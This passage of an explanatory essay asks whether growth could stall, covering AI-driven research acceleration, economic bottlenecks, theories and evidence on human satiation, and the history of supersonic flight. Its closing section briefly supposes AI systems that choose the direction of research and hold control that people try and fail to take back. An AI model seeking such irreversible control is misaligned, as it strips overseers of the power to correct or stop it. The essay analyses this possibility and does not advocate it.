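Today's partial automation is a weaker case. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each improvement in AI must help research for acceleration to sustain itself. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since early 2025. That estimate uses a figure for AI's contribution that they consider too high, but they also think the effect is getting stronger.

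*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Gains in capability let those researchers do more kinds of tasks but do not add to their number. If AI becomes more efficient without learning the remaining essential tasks, people still have to do them, and growth slows again.

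Chips could also hold back AI research, since much of it consists of experiments that need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) modelled the AI industry in two ways. In their baseline model, extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, they can hardly do so at all.

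A shortage of chips would matter less if AI also helped to design and manufacture them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for expanding chip production alone. These are judgements, but a formal model also produced accelerating growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors, and output in the model became infinite within six years.

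### The slowest essential task

Many economists doubt that growth would explode like this, because output depends on many tasks and the slowest essential one can hold back the rest. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its users aren't 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links.

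Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links could matter. Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that now makes up a share $x$ of GDP. Output would multiply by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with $\sigma$ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Unlimited cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth if $\sigma$ is 0.3, but more than triple it if $\sigma$ is 0.75. The size of the objection therefore depends heavily on a number that economists estimate from past substitution between tasks.

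Those figures are for a fixed list of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation spreads and helps produce new ideas. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

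If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year at either pace, because that is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. At the slower pace, this future looks the same for the next 75 years as one with full automation, so people could not tell from accelerating growth whether an explosion or a slowdown would follow.

The slower simulation assumes that AI will resemble earlier automation, and it relies on rough historical estimates, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over. Davidson and Halperin's group included bottlenecks in their model and found that explosive growth still occurs if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast the last tasks will be automated and whether some will always need people.

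Weak links can also produce a short burst of growth inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. Reducing one process's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and progress then stalls until the other improves.

Long-run economic growth still depends on population growth if automation is never complete. In Jones and Tonetti's central case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the slower pace of improvement, the long-run growth rate is 19 times the population growth rate. They assume that population grows 1% a year indefinitely, which eventually gives economic growth of 19% a year. But the United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s, and with a constant population the same formula gives long-run growth of zero.

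## Deciding whether satisfied people would stop inventing

Even an unlimited supply of researchers would achieve little if nobody wanted the results. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes thought people in rich countries might have nearly enough within a century. He forecast living standards four to eight times as high if there were no major wars and no large rise in population. That takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

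Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only when satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But Keynes thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, by which he meant that they would rather spend their remaining energy on something other than getting richer. Most would still want a little work, and he guessed fifteen hours a week would be enough.

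Keynes's forecast was about the pursuit of wealth, and he did not say that invention would stop. To conclude that it would, a forecaster also has to assume that inventors work mainly for money, or depend on people who do, and that the people who still want more are too few or too poor to keep technology growing by themselves.

Gunther Stent's 1969 book gives a reason why the drive to invent might fade. According to reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent thought progress depended on a "will to power", the desire to control the outside world for one's own ends. Children who grow up in insecurity develop a strong will to power because they need to control events to survive. As adults, they make discoveries that give everyone more security. Their own children then grow up safer and less driven, so progress gradually removes the drive it depends on. Stent took the beats and hippies as an early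 sign of this. In the end, he thought, a few driven people would do the minimum needed to keep the economy running for everyone else.

Stent dated the start of the will to power's decline to the nineteenth century, when industry and liberal democracy made Western life safer. But output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate since then. If he was right, either the decline takes many generations to slow growth or growth depends mostly on something else. The mechanism should also work in reverse, so that if progress stopped and life became dangerous again, parents would raise more driven children. A permanent plateau therefore requires security to last after most people have stopped working for it.

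De Grey predicts a similar ending, but his prediction does not depend on a change in how people raise children. He expects technology to defeat ageing and infection, prevent earthquakes and hurricanes, protect the Earth from asteroids, and then remove the smaller irritations that people notice next. He argues that progress needs a motive, such as national pride, greed or humanitarian concern, so it will slow once no burden is left. He thinks this will happen in every field at roughly the same time, as he believes it already has in aviation.

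His argument works only if the list of irritations ends, and he doesn't explain why it would. If each solution reveals another problem, people could keep inventing indefinitely. National pride and greed, two of his own examples of motives, also don't depend on having a burden to remove. Someone in perfect comfort might still want their country to reach another star first.

### What farmers did with their surplus

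Dickerson, the chemist among Stent's two reviewers, replied that people had been similarly freed from economic pressure before. When hunters became farmers around 9000 BC, one family could produce enough food for many people. A few may have spent their new free time idle, but most did not. Farmers traded their surplus for things they couldn't make, which allowed some people to work full time as craftsmen and led to cities, writing and new technology.

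Dickerson imagines a scholar of hunting who complains that the new farmers have lost the will to hunt. The scholar is right about hunting, but he cannot foresee metalworking, which hardly anyone could develop while a day away from the hunt might mean starvation. Dickerson thinks Stent makes the same mistake when he assumes that people freed from today's problems will find nothing else to do.

The example shows that a surplus doesn't always lead to idleness, but it doesn't show what satisfied people would do, because most early farmers were still poor and artisans had to work for their food. The surplus freed some people to work on crafts, but most people still lacked things they wanted.

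Dickerson also gives a reason to expect people to keep inventing when they no longer need to. Intelligence and curiosity help people survive, so natural selection should have favoured societies that encouraged them. A curious person may go on doing research after every practical problem has been solved. Stent's answer was that people would lose interest as science became more abstract and its findings meant less to them. Delbruck, the other reviewer, found much of the book persuasive, but Dickerson objected that Stent called chemistry and biology dead ends because their subject matter was finite, and physics a dead end because its subject matter was infinite.

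### How much satisfaction further growth could add

Economists represent satisfaction with a utility function, which gives a number for each level of consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses several, including

$$u(c) = \bar{u} - \frac{1}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is consumption per person, with the current American average set to 1, and $\bar{u}$ is a limit that utility approaches but never reaches. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero and chooses $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a typical estimate for the United States. Then $\bar{u}$ is 7 and today's utility is 6.

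The table compares this function with logarithmic utility, which has no limit. Both start at 6.

| Consumption | Utility with a limit of 7 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 6.875 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.6 |
| infinite | 7 | infinite |

With the limit, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and all later growth, even to infinity, adds only another 0.5. At 2% growth a year, people would get half of all the remaining gains in the next 35 years.

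Even if utility has an upper limit, people are never fully satiated, because more consumption always adds some utility. Whether they work for more depends on how burdensome the work is. Suppose they choose their own working hours, and the burden of work rises with the square of the hours. With the bounded function, an eightfold rise in output per hour leads them to halve their hours, so consumption rises fourfold. With logarithmic utility, they would not change their hours. In this example, bounded utility makes consumption grow more slowly than productivity but does not stop its growth.

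People might stop sooner if growth were dangerous. Jones imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of human extinction. Both figures are illustrative. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run the system for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the bounded utility function, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

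The earlier paper *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for dangerous technologies in general. As people get richer, they may value safety so much more than extra consumption that the best rate of consumption growth falls, in some cases to zero. People in such a society still want better technology for staying alive. In the table, someone with 100 times today's consumption can gain at most 0.01 a year from consuming more, whereas each additional year of life is worth 6.99. Medicine and safety might therefore be the last fields in which people lose the motive to invent. De Grey's forecast addresses this by assuming that ageing will already have been defeated, though people could still want protection from accidents.

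### New kinds of goods raise the limit

The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, questions whether utility has a single limit. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Economists there might correctly find that utility approaches a limit as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today is probably better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. Modern medicine and telephones do things that horses cannot, so they raise the limit.

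In Trammell's model, each kind of good has its own limit, and total utility is the sum over all kinds. One version gives

$$U = N\left(1 - \frac{N}{C}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of kinds of goods and $C$ is total consumption, spread evenly over them and larger than $N$. With one kind of good, ten units of consumption give a utility of 0.9, and infinite consumption gives 1. With two kinds, the same ten units give 1.6. If $N$ and $C$ both keep doubling, utility keeps doubling too.

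Only goods that do something new count towards $N$. A loaf twice the usual size does not count, because people could already buy two loaves. Trammell's model takes the arrival of new goods as given. If people were satisfied with what they had and stopped paying for research, the limit would stop rising, so a forecaster still needs to know who would pay to invent new goods.

### Saint-Paul's model of a satiated economy

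Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, builds that decision into a model of growth. Each person's utility from a single good is

$$u(c) = c - \frac{\beta c^2}{2},$$

where $\beta$ now measures how quickly a person gets enough of the good, and has nothing to do with how hard ideas are to find. Another small amount adds $1 - \beta c$ per unit. That falls to zero when consumption reaches $1/\beta$, which economists call the bliss point. Unlike Jones's function, this one allows complete satiation.

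People can be satiated in every existing good and still benefit from a new one. If they spread total consumption $C$ evenly over $N$ goods, utility is

$$U = C - \frac{\beta C^2}{2N},$$

and its highest possible value, $N/(2\beta)$, rises without limit as $N$ grows.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, so the bliss point is 10 units of each good. There are 100 goods and people consume 1,000 units a year, which leaves them satiated with a utility of 500. Inventing another good takes 10 units. If a planner diverts 10 units to research for one year, utility drops by 0.05 to 499.95 that year. From then on, people can spread their 1,000 units over 101 goods, and utility is 504.95 a year, 4.95 higher than before the research.

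The loss is tiny because the last units of each good were worth almost nothing, while the first units of the new good have their full value. A planner maximising satisfaction would therefore not leave the economy permanently satiated. If the planner discounts the future by 4% a year, it is worth inventing more goods until people consume only about 2.5 units of each. People would then still want more of every good, but they would have about four times as many goods.

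A market can end up satiated because firms decide whether to invent by comparing financial returns, not the satisfaction a new good would bring. Suppose a firm with a patent can charge 6% more than its costs before imitators undercut it. If satiated customers buy 10 units of its product a year, its yearly profit is 0.6 units, a 6% return on the 10 units it spent on research. If the interest rate is higher than that, the firm does better by lending its money, and nobody invents the good.

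The firm must pay the full market price for the resources it uses in research, even though using them to make more of the existing goods would add almost nothing to people's satisfaction. Prices do not reflect this because they follow the cost of production. People also have no reason to save more than they need to stay satiated, so the interest rate can remain too high for research. Better technology then reduces investment, since people can reach the same bliss point with fewer machines.

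In another version of this ending, firms do invent new goods, until making the existing ones takes up all the available output. Cheaper research can then reduce the final number of goods, because firms start inventing sooner and people's savings go into research instead of machines. The smaller stock of machines cannot supply as many products.

### A leisure society or a consumer society

The same market can also avoid satiation if people expect enough new goods. They save more because money will be more useful to them later. Their savings lower the interest rate, which makes research more profitable, and firms introduce the goods that people expected. If people expect few new goods, they save less, interest rates stay higher and few goods appear. Either expectation can come true with the same tastes and technology.

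With the numbers above, if people discount the future by 4% a year, the interest rate falls to 4% on the unsatiated path. Firms can then break even by selling about 6.7 units of each good instead of 10. Competition leads them to introduce new products until sales of each fall to that level, so people never reach their bliss points.

Productivity has been constant so far, and output on both paths eventually levels off. Saint-Paul then lets productivity grow. If working hours are fixed, the satiated economy grows at the same percentage rate as the unsatiated one, though at a lower level. Firms keep adding new goods, and people buy as much of each as they want.

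When people can choose their hours, complete satiation is impossible, because nobody would work if another unit of consumption were worth nothing. But they can approach it for ever. Saint-Paul calls this path a leisure society and the unsatiated one, in which people keep working full hours, a consumer society. Their growth rates satisfy

$$g_{\text{leisure}} = 2g_{\text{consumer}} - (r_s - \rho),$$

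where $r_s$ is the interest rate at satiation and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. With $r_s$ at 6% and $\rho$ at 4%, a leisure society can exist alongside a consumer society that grows between 1% and 2% a year. If the consumer society grows 1.5% a year, the leisure society grows 1%, while its working hours fall by 0.5% a year. After a century, output is about 4.4 times its starting level in the first and 2.7 times in the second.

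At growth rates somewhat above 2%, wages can rise faster than the value of extra consumption falls. People then keep working full hours even when almost satiated, so long hours don't prove that they still have important unmet wants. Saint-Paul suggests that the United States and Europe may have settled on different paths of this kind, but he doesn't test this.

The published article, *Secular satiation* (2021), also describes the leisure society, in which working hours fall towards zero and people get ever closer to wanting nothing more, yet output still grows exponentially. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates satiation with the end of growth. But the result depends on the large assumption that productivity rises at a fixed rate whatever people do, even though their wants determine how many new goods firms invent.

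If productivity depends on research, a leisure society could undermine its own growth. If research hours fell by 0.5% a year, like all other working hours, technology would reach a ceiling, just as it would if the number of researchers shrank. Technology would therefore keep advancing in a leisure society only if some people kept doing research while everyone else worked less, or if machines did the research.

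### Rivalry and people who still want more

Relative needs could motivate some of this effort. A person who wants to be richer than average cannot satisfy that want by getting richer at the same rate as everyone else. Trammell points out that this rivalry would also explain why people save even though they expect to be better off later, since extra money will still help them keep up with neighbours who are getting richer too.

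But some evidence suggests that rivalry is not the main reason people want more. A commentary with Keynes's title, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), points out that if people recognised keeping up with the neighbours as a widespread harm, some political movement would probably campaign against it. Even Green parties that oppose growth rarely argue that it does harm. Perhaps people don't notice the harm, or perhaps they want much of what they buy for its own sake.

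Rivalry need not produce technology, since people can compete over house plots, sporting titles or fashions without inventing anything. Competition between armies or companies is more likely to require inventions, and it can continue even when the people involved are comfortable, because falling behind may be dangerous.

People may also work for others. Keynes expected that it would remain reasonable to pursue economic aims for other people after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. A satisfied researcher might still look for a cure for someone else's disease. Satisfied people in rich countries would therefore still have a strong motive for research as long as there was poverty elsewhere.

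Both Keynes and Stent expected a driven minority to remain. Keynes described people with "intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" who would go on pursuing wealth after others had stopped admiring them for it. No level of wealth would satisfy such a person, who is always working for some later result and "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens".

A minority can matter far more to technology than to most other kinds of work, because everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. But if only 1% of research effort remained, and progress were proportional to effort, technology that had been growing 1% a year would at first grow only 0.01% a year. The minority would also need money. In Saint-Paul's model, when people differ in patience, the patient ones save until they are satiated and the impatient ones end up with almost no wealth, so the people who still want more cannot pay for the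 research. Keynes's money-makers, by contrast, save because they are never satisfied.

Selection could make the driven minority larger. Suppose that driven people are 1% of the population, that each couple among them has three children who grow up equally driven, and that every other couple has two. If a generation lasts 30 years, driven people would become the majority in about 340 years. If research effort grew in line with their numbers, and ideas got harder to find as quickly as they have in the United States, annual technological growth would still be below 0.04% after a century but would reach about 0.3% by the time driven people became the majority. Someone looking only at the first century could easily conclude that growth had ended for good.

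This recovery depends on how many children take after their parents. If fewer than two of the three did, the driven minority would shrink unless enough people from other families joined it. Stent theorises that security reduces the share of children who take after their driven parents, whereas Dickerson expects selection to favour groups that encourage curiosity and initiative. The minority also might not have more children than other people. Now that most people can choose how many children to have, selection may favour those who want large families, whether or not they want better technology.

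## Testing whether wants are levelling off

If growth is bringing people close to having all they want, the richest people in the richest countries should show signs of it first. Researchers have looked for these signs in what households buy, how much money people ask for, how they feel and how long they work.

### Spending on particular goods

An Engel curve plots what households spend on a good against their income. Where the curve is flat, richer households spend no more on the good than slightly poorer ones. *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory* (Moneta and Chai, 2014) estimates these curves from a long-running British survey of household spending and finds that they flatten at high incomes for a wide range of goods and services.

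Some curves even peak and then fall. Saint-Paul, whose model of a satiated economy assumes such limits, notes that spending on travel services peaked in both the 1968 and 1988 curves. A peak can mean that richer households have had enough, or that they have switched to something better, as when people stop taking the bus because they own a car. Saint-Paul finds it implausible that switching explains the peak in travel.

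The peaks do not always last. The curve for leisure services had a peak in 1968 but not in later years, probably because companies had started to offer new kinds of leisure. Energy also lost its peak between 1968 and 1978, likely because the oil shock changed prices. Moneta and Chai found that the curves also tended to shift when the distribution of income changed. They therefore doubt that a flat curve can predict a slowdown in demand.

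*Escaping Satiation Dynamics* (Chai and Moneta, 2014), a companion paper, compared 18 categories of spending in 1974 and 2001, after adjusting for prices. It estimated the slope of each curve without assuming a formula for the curve's shape. In 1974, the slope fell to zero at some level of spending in all 18 categories, although the evidence was strong in only five. By 2001, the slope no longer reached zero for fish, catering, women's outer clothing or newspapers. Between the two years, the level at which spending flattened nearly quadrupled for clothing and fell by about four-fifths for milk.

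Chai and Moneta suspect that companies invent new products when demand for the old ones slows. As people began to worry about sugar and weight, for example, food companies sold them artificial sweeteners. Spending on telephone services flattened in the 1974 curve, before most people had heard of answering machines, mobile phones or the internet. But the method can't separate the effects of inventions from those of changing prices or rising inequality. It is also least reliable at the top of the curve, where satiation should appear, because the survey includes few very rich households.

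Even perfect data of this kind could not show satiation in every category at once. Chai and Moneta plot spending on each category against a household's total spending. When the total rises by a pound, some category must rise too, so the curves can't all be flat. People who had enough of everything would instead save more, give more away or work less.

### How much money people say they want

Researchers can also ask people directly how much they want. Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). Each person chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion in tenfold steps. Every prize had the same odds, so that nobody would choose a small one because it seemed easier to win (Bain, *How much money do people want to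 achieve their ideal life?*, 2022).

Someone with unlimited wants should always choose the $100 billion, but only 8% to 39% of people did, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. People who chose the $100 billion tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they placed more value on power and success. A country's level of development made no clear difference, although limited wants should be more common in rich countries if growth satisfies people's wants.

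These limits still leave room for a lot of growth. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats the study's calculation that $1 million is only $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78, so $10 million is $250,000 a year. World output per person is about $14,000, and would have to rise about 18-fold for everyone to have that much. At 2% growth, this would take about 145 years.

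The answers also depend on what money can buy today. People who ask for $10 million are presumably thinking of houses, travel and free time, not of a treatment for ageing that nobody has invented. Like the horse owners in Trammell's example, they may have enough of the goods they know about and still want new ones.

Some economists replied that Richard Easterlin had already shown wants to be insatiable. His evidence came from an American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, that listed ten goods such as a second car, travel and a holiday home. On average, people wanted about two more of these goods than they had, and Easterlin concluded that the gap stayed the same as incomes rose. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed all 11,865 respondents and found that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants and that about a third had none.

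A list of ten goods is a poor test for either side, because anyone who owns all ten will appear to want nothing more. Bain acknowledges this in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* and turns to broader questions in the same survey, where only about half of people said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. But that proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, while the country was getting richer. Bain suggests that cuts to public services made people more anxious to have money of their own.

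### Whether more money still makes people happier

The best-known evidence that wants level off comes from research on happiness. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. They found that day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising, although people's overall judgement of their lives kept improving at higher incomes.

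Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. His phone app prompted 33,391 employed Americans at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale, collecting 1.7 million ratings. Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling added about the same amount. The slope was almost identical above and below $80,000. The volunteers were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched those of the whole population.

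Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traced part of the conflict to the Gallup questions. People could only answer yes or no when asked whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment during much of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes, so the survey in effect measured unhappiness and couldn't detect whether some of them were happier than others.

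They next divided Killingsworth's volunteers by happiness. Among the least happy 15% to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, possibly because money does little to relieve bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The plateau found in 2010 was therefore real, but it applied only to an unhappy minority.

Bennedsen (2024) reanalysed the data in *Income and emotional well-being*, noting that the earlier analysis had fixed the possible turning point at $100,000 in advance. When he let the data determine it, he found a plateau above roughly $200,000 for happy and unhappy people alike. But the data group incomes into 15 brackets, and the plateau rests on only the three above that point. Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing a firm conclusion.

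People with far more money report being more satisfied. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared his volunteers with 2,129 millionaires and 49 of the richest Americans. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The comparison doesn't establish that money made the wealthy groups satisfied, and because they were asked about their lives as a whole, it doesn't directly test Bennedsen's plateau in day-to-day feelings.

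The effect of income on daily feelings is small in any case. Killingsworth and colleagues report a difference of about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If the same relationship held for a whole country over time, a century of 2% annual growth would add about 3.5 points.

The link between income and well-being may not hold over time, because all of these studies compare richer and poorer people in the same period. Some of the benefit could come from being richer than other people, which growth can't give to everyone. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income* finds that life satisfaction levels off at about €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and, only partly, €80,000 in the United States. These thresholds should be similar if they show when people have enough goods. The large differences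 suggest that people judge their income partly by local standards, as Keynes's relative needs would imply.

*Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (Akkiraju and Rao, 2025) used ten years of Gallup data on 2.05 million Americans. Stress became less common as household income rose to about $63,000, then more common above that, even though life satisfaction kept rising. Akkiraju and Rao suspect that the way affluent people live causes the added stress. If so, these people have not settled down to enjoy what they have, and some may be straining for more.

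### Wanting without enjoying

People could still be motivated even if their happiness were proven to have levelled off. Experiments on rats suggest that the brain processes that make an animal pursue something are partly separate from those that make the animal enjoy it.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area, rats pressed the lever repeatedly, in one case thousands of times in 12 hours. When Olds and Milner turned off the current, the rats soon stopped. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats had one hour a day in which they could press for either food or brain stimulation. Some chose stimulation so often that they starved.

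A hungry rat eats until it is full, but these rats never seemed to get enough. People with a similar device might therefore keep using it without ever being satisfied. That would still be bad for technology, because they would be motivated to press the lever but no longer to invent.

Many researchers at first assumed that the current felt pleasant and that dopamine, a brain chemical, caused the pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate by themselves, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. They apparently still liked food but no longer wanted it.

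Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the opposite in 1991. Electrical stimulation made rats eat more, but their faces showed no extra pleasure in the taste. A person could likewise keep pursuing wealth or new products after these stopped making them happier. The experiments are only suggestive evidence of this, since a rat's appetite for sugar is much simpler than a plan to found a company. But they make happiness surveys a poor guide to when people will stop trying to get more.

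### Working hours and health spending

Working hours are a more direct test, because people who have enough should take further productivity gains as free time. The next table uses OECD figures from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), published by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute. The last column shows when hours would reach Keynes's 15 a week, or 780 a year, if each country's average rate of change continued.

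| Country | Hours in 1985 | Hours in 2024 | Change per year | Years until 15 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,796 | −0.12% | about 700 |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,512 | −0.17% | about 400 |
| France | 1,654 | 1,491 | −0.27% | about 240 |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,617 | −0.66% | about 110 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,331 | −0.58% | about 90 |

JILPT warns against comparing the levels between countries, because the sources and methods differ. The figures also include part-time workers, so the average can fall when more people take part-time jobs, even if nobody who already has a job works less. The decline isn't steady either, as hours in Japan have risen slightly since 2020.

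Longer-run evidence supports the same conclusion. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year in developed countries since 1870, enough to halve them in about 150 years. They conclude that Keynes was right about the direction and "wildly off" about the size. In the United States after the Second World War, hours per worker also kept falling, and hours per person of working age held steady only because many more people took jobs.

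If productivity grows 2% a year and hours fall by 0.4%, output per worker grows by about 1.6%. People are then taking about a fifth of the gain as free time and the rest as goods. If their wants were completely satisfied, they would take all of it as free time, and hours would fall by about 2% a year, much faster than in any country in the table.

The fall in hours may still be a sign of diminishing wants. At 2% productivity growth, Jones's bounded utility function would halve hours in about 105 years, while logarithmic utility would keep them constant. The actual fall lies between the two. Both functions belong to a standard family in which hours fall as wages rise only if utility has an upper limit. The fall is therefore evidence of such a limit, but only if people freely chose to work less. Labour laws, trade unions and taxes also reduced hours.

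Technology depends more on what researchers do than on what the average worker does. Companies such as those in the chip industry have hired many more researchers while average working hours have fallen.

People have also moved much of their spending towards staying alive. In a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (2013), Jones reports that health spending in the United States rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%. The share also rose in every other OECD country with data for the period. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Jones argue that this happened because an extra year of life has become more valuable relative to further consumption. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2005) gives a third car as an example of such consumption.

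Here, satiation in some goods strengthens demand for health care, which needs a great deal of research. However, health spending can also rise because populations age or because hospitals charge more. The model has not forecast US health spending especially well so far. Its estimate of the best share was 25% to 35% of GDP by 2050, but the actual share was about 18% in the mid-2020s, hardly higher than in 2013.

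### Why airliners stopped getting faster

De Grey attributes the lack of progress in aviation since Concorde to a loss of interest, writing that "we couldn't be bothered". Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. British Airways and Air France flew it from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown that fast since.

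If passengers wanted no more speed, they would not care about a shorter flight even if it cost nothing extra. But during Concorde's 27 years of service, some paid thousands of dollars to fly on it. Most others could never afford to.

The main reason was fuel. Air resists an aircraft much more strongly above the speed of sound. At cruising speed, Concorde's lift was only about seven times its drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so its engines had to push more than twice as hard for each tonne in the air. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, and the oil shock later that year raised its running costs further. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

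Noise was the other obstacle. In 1964, the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 sonic booms. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. The Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. People on the ground wanted quiet more than passengers wanted speed, and this conflict stopped the technology even though neither group was satisfied.

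Forecasters need to distinguish demand that is too weak to cover the cost from demand that is satiated, because only the first kind can return. De Grey could reply that high cost and weak motivation amount to the same thing, since people would have paid for speed if they had wanted it enough. But the number of people willing to pay changes with costs and incomes. Suppose a supersonic ticket costs $3,500 more and saves three and a half hours. Only people who value their time at $1,000 an hour or more will buy it. If engineers cut the extra cost to $350, anyone who values an hour at $100 or more will buy it. Rising incomes have the same effect as falling costs, because people usually value their time more as they earn more.

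There are signs that supersonic passenger flight is returning. In January 2025, the American company Boom broke the sound barrier with a small test aircraft and reported that no sonic boom reached the ground. In June, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set noise limits instead, with final rules due by mid-2027. NASA's X-59, which has a long, thin nose designed to reduce the sonic boom to a soft thump, first flew that October. United, American and Japan Airlines have signed agreements with Boom for its planned airliner. There was still no supersonic passenger service in 2026, and Boom may fail, as earlier companies did, but engineers and investors are trying again.

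Aviation also kept improving. New airliners burn about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1970, because airlines wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones. Improvement shifted from speed to cost, much as household spending shifts to other goods when the Engel curve for one flattens. Satiation in particular goods is common, and innovation sometimes reverses it, but no country, however rich, has yet shown satiation with goods in general.

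## Deciding whether AI in control would slow progress or speed it up

Even if people always want more, they could lose the power to decide how fast technology grows. If AI systems made that decision, human wants would matter only as far as the systems took them into account. Writers have predicted outcomes ranging from runaway growth to a permanent halt.

### Who does the research and who chooses it

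People often conflate three claims about AI and research: that AI does the research, writing the code and running the experiments; that AI also chooses the research, deciding which problems to pursue and how fast; and that people can no longer overrule those choices.

AI that only does the research people assign it is not in control, however much of the work it does. If a drug company's machines do all the laboratory work but its directors choose which diseases to work on, the directors are still in control. If the directors let the machines choose the diseases too, the machines have autonomous control, though the directors can reverse this. If the directors later try to take the decision back and fail, the machines' control may be permanent.

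*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two futures that differ in a similar way. In one, AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still set the direction and judge the results. In the other, AI systems design their own successors, and people mostly check what the systems have done. People would still have the final say in the second future if they understood the process well enough to stop it.

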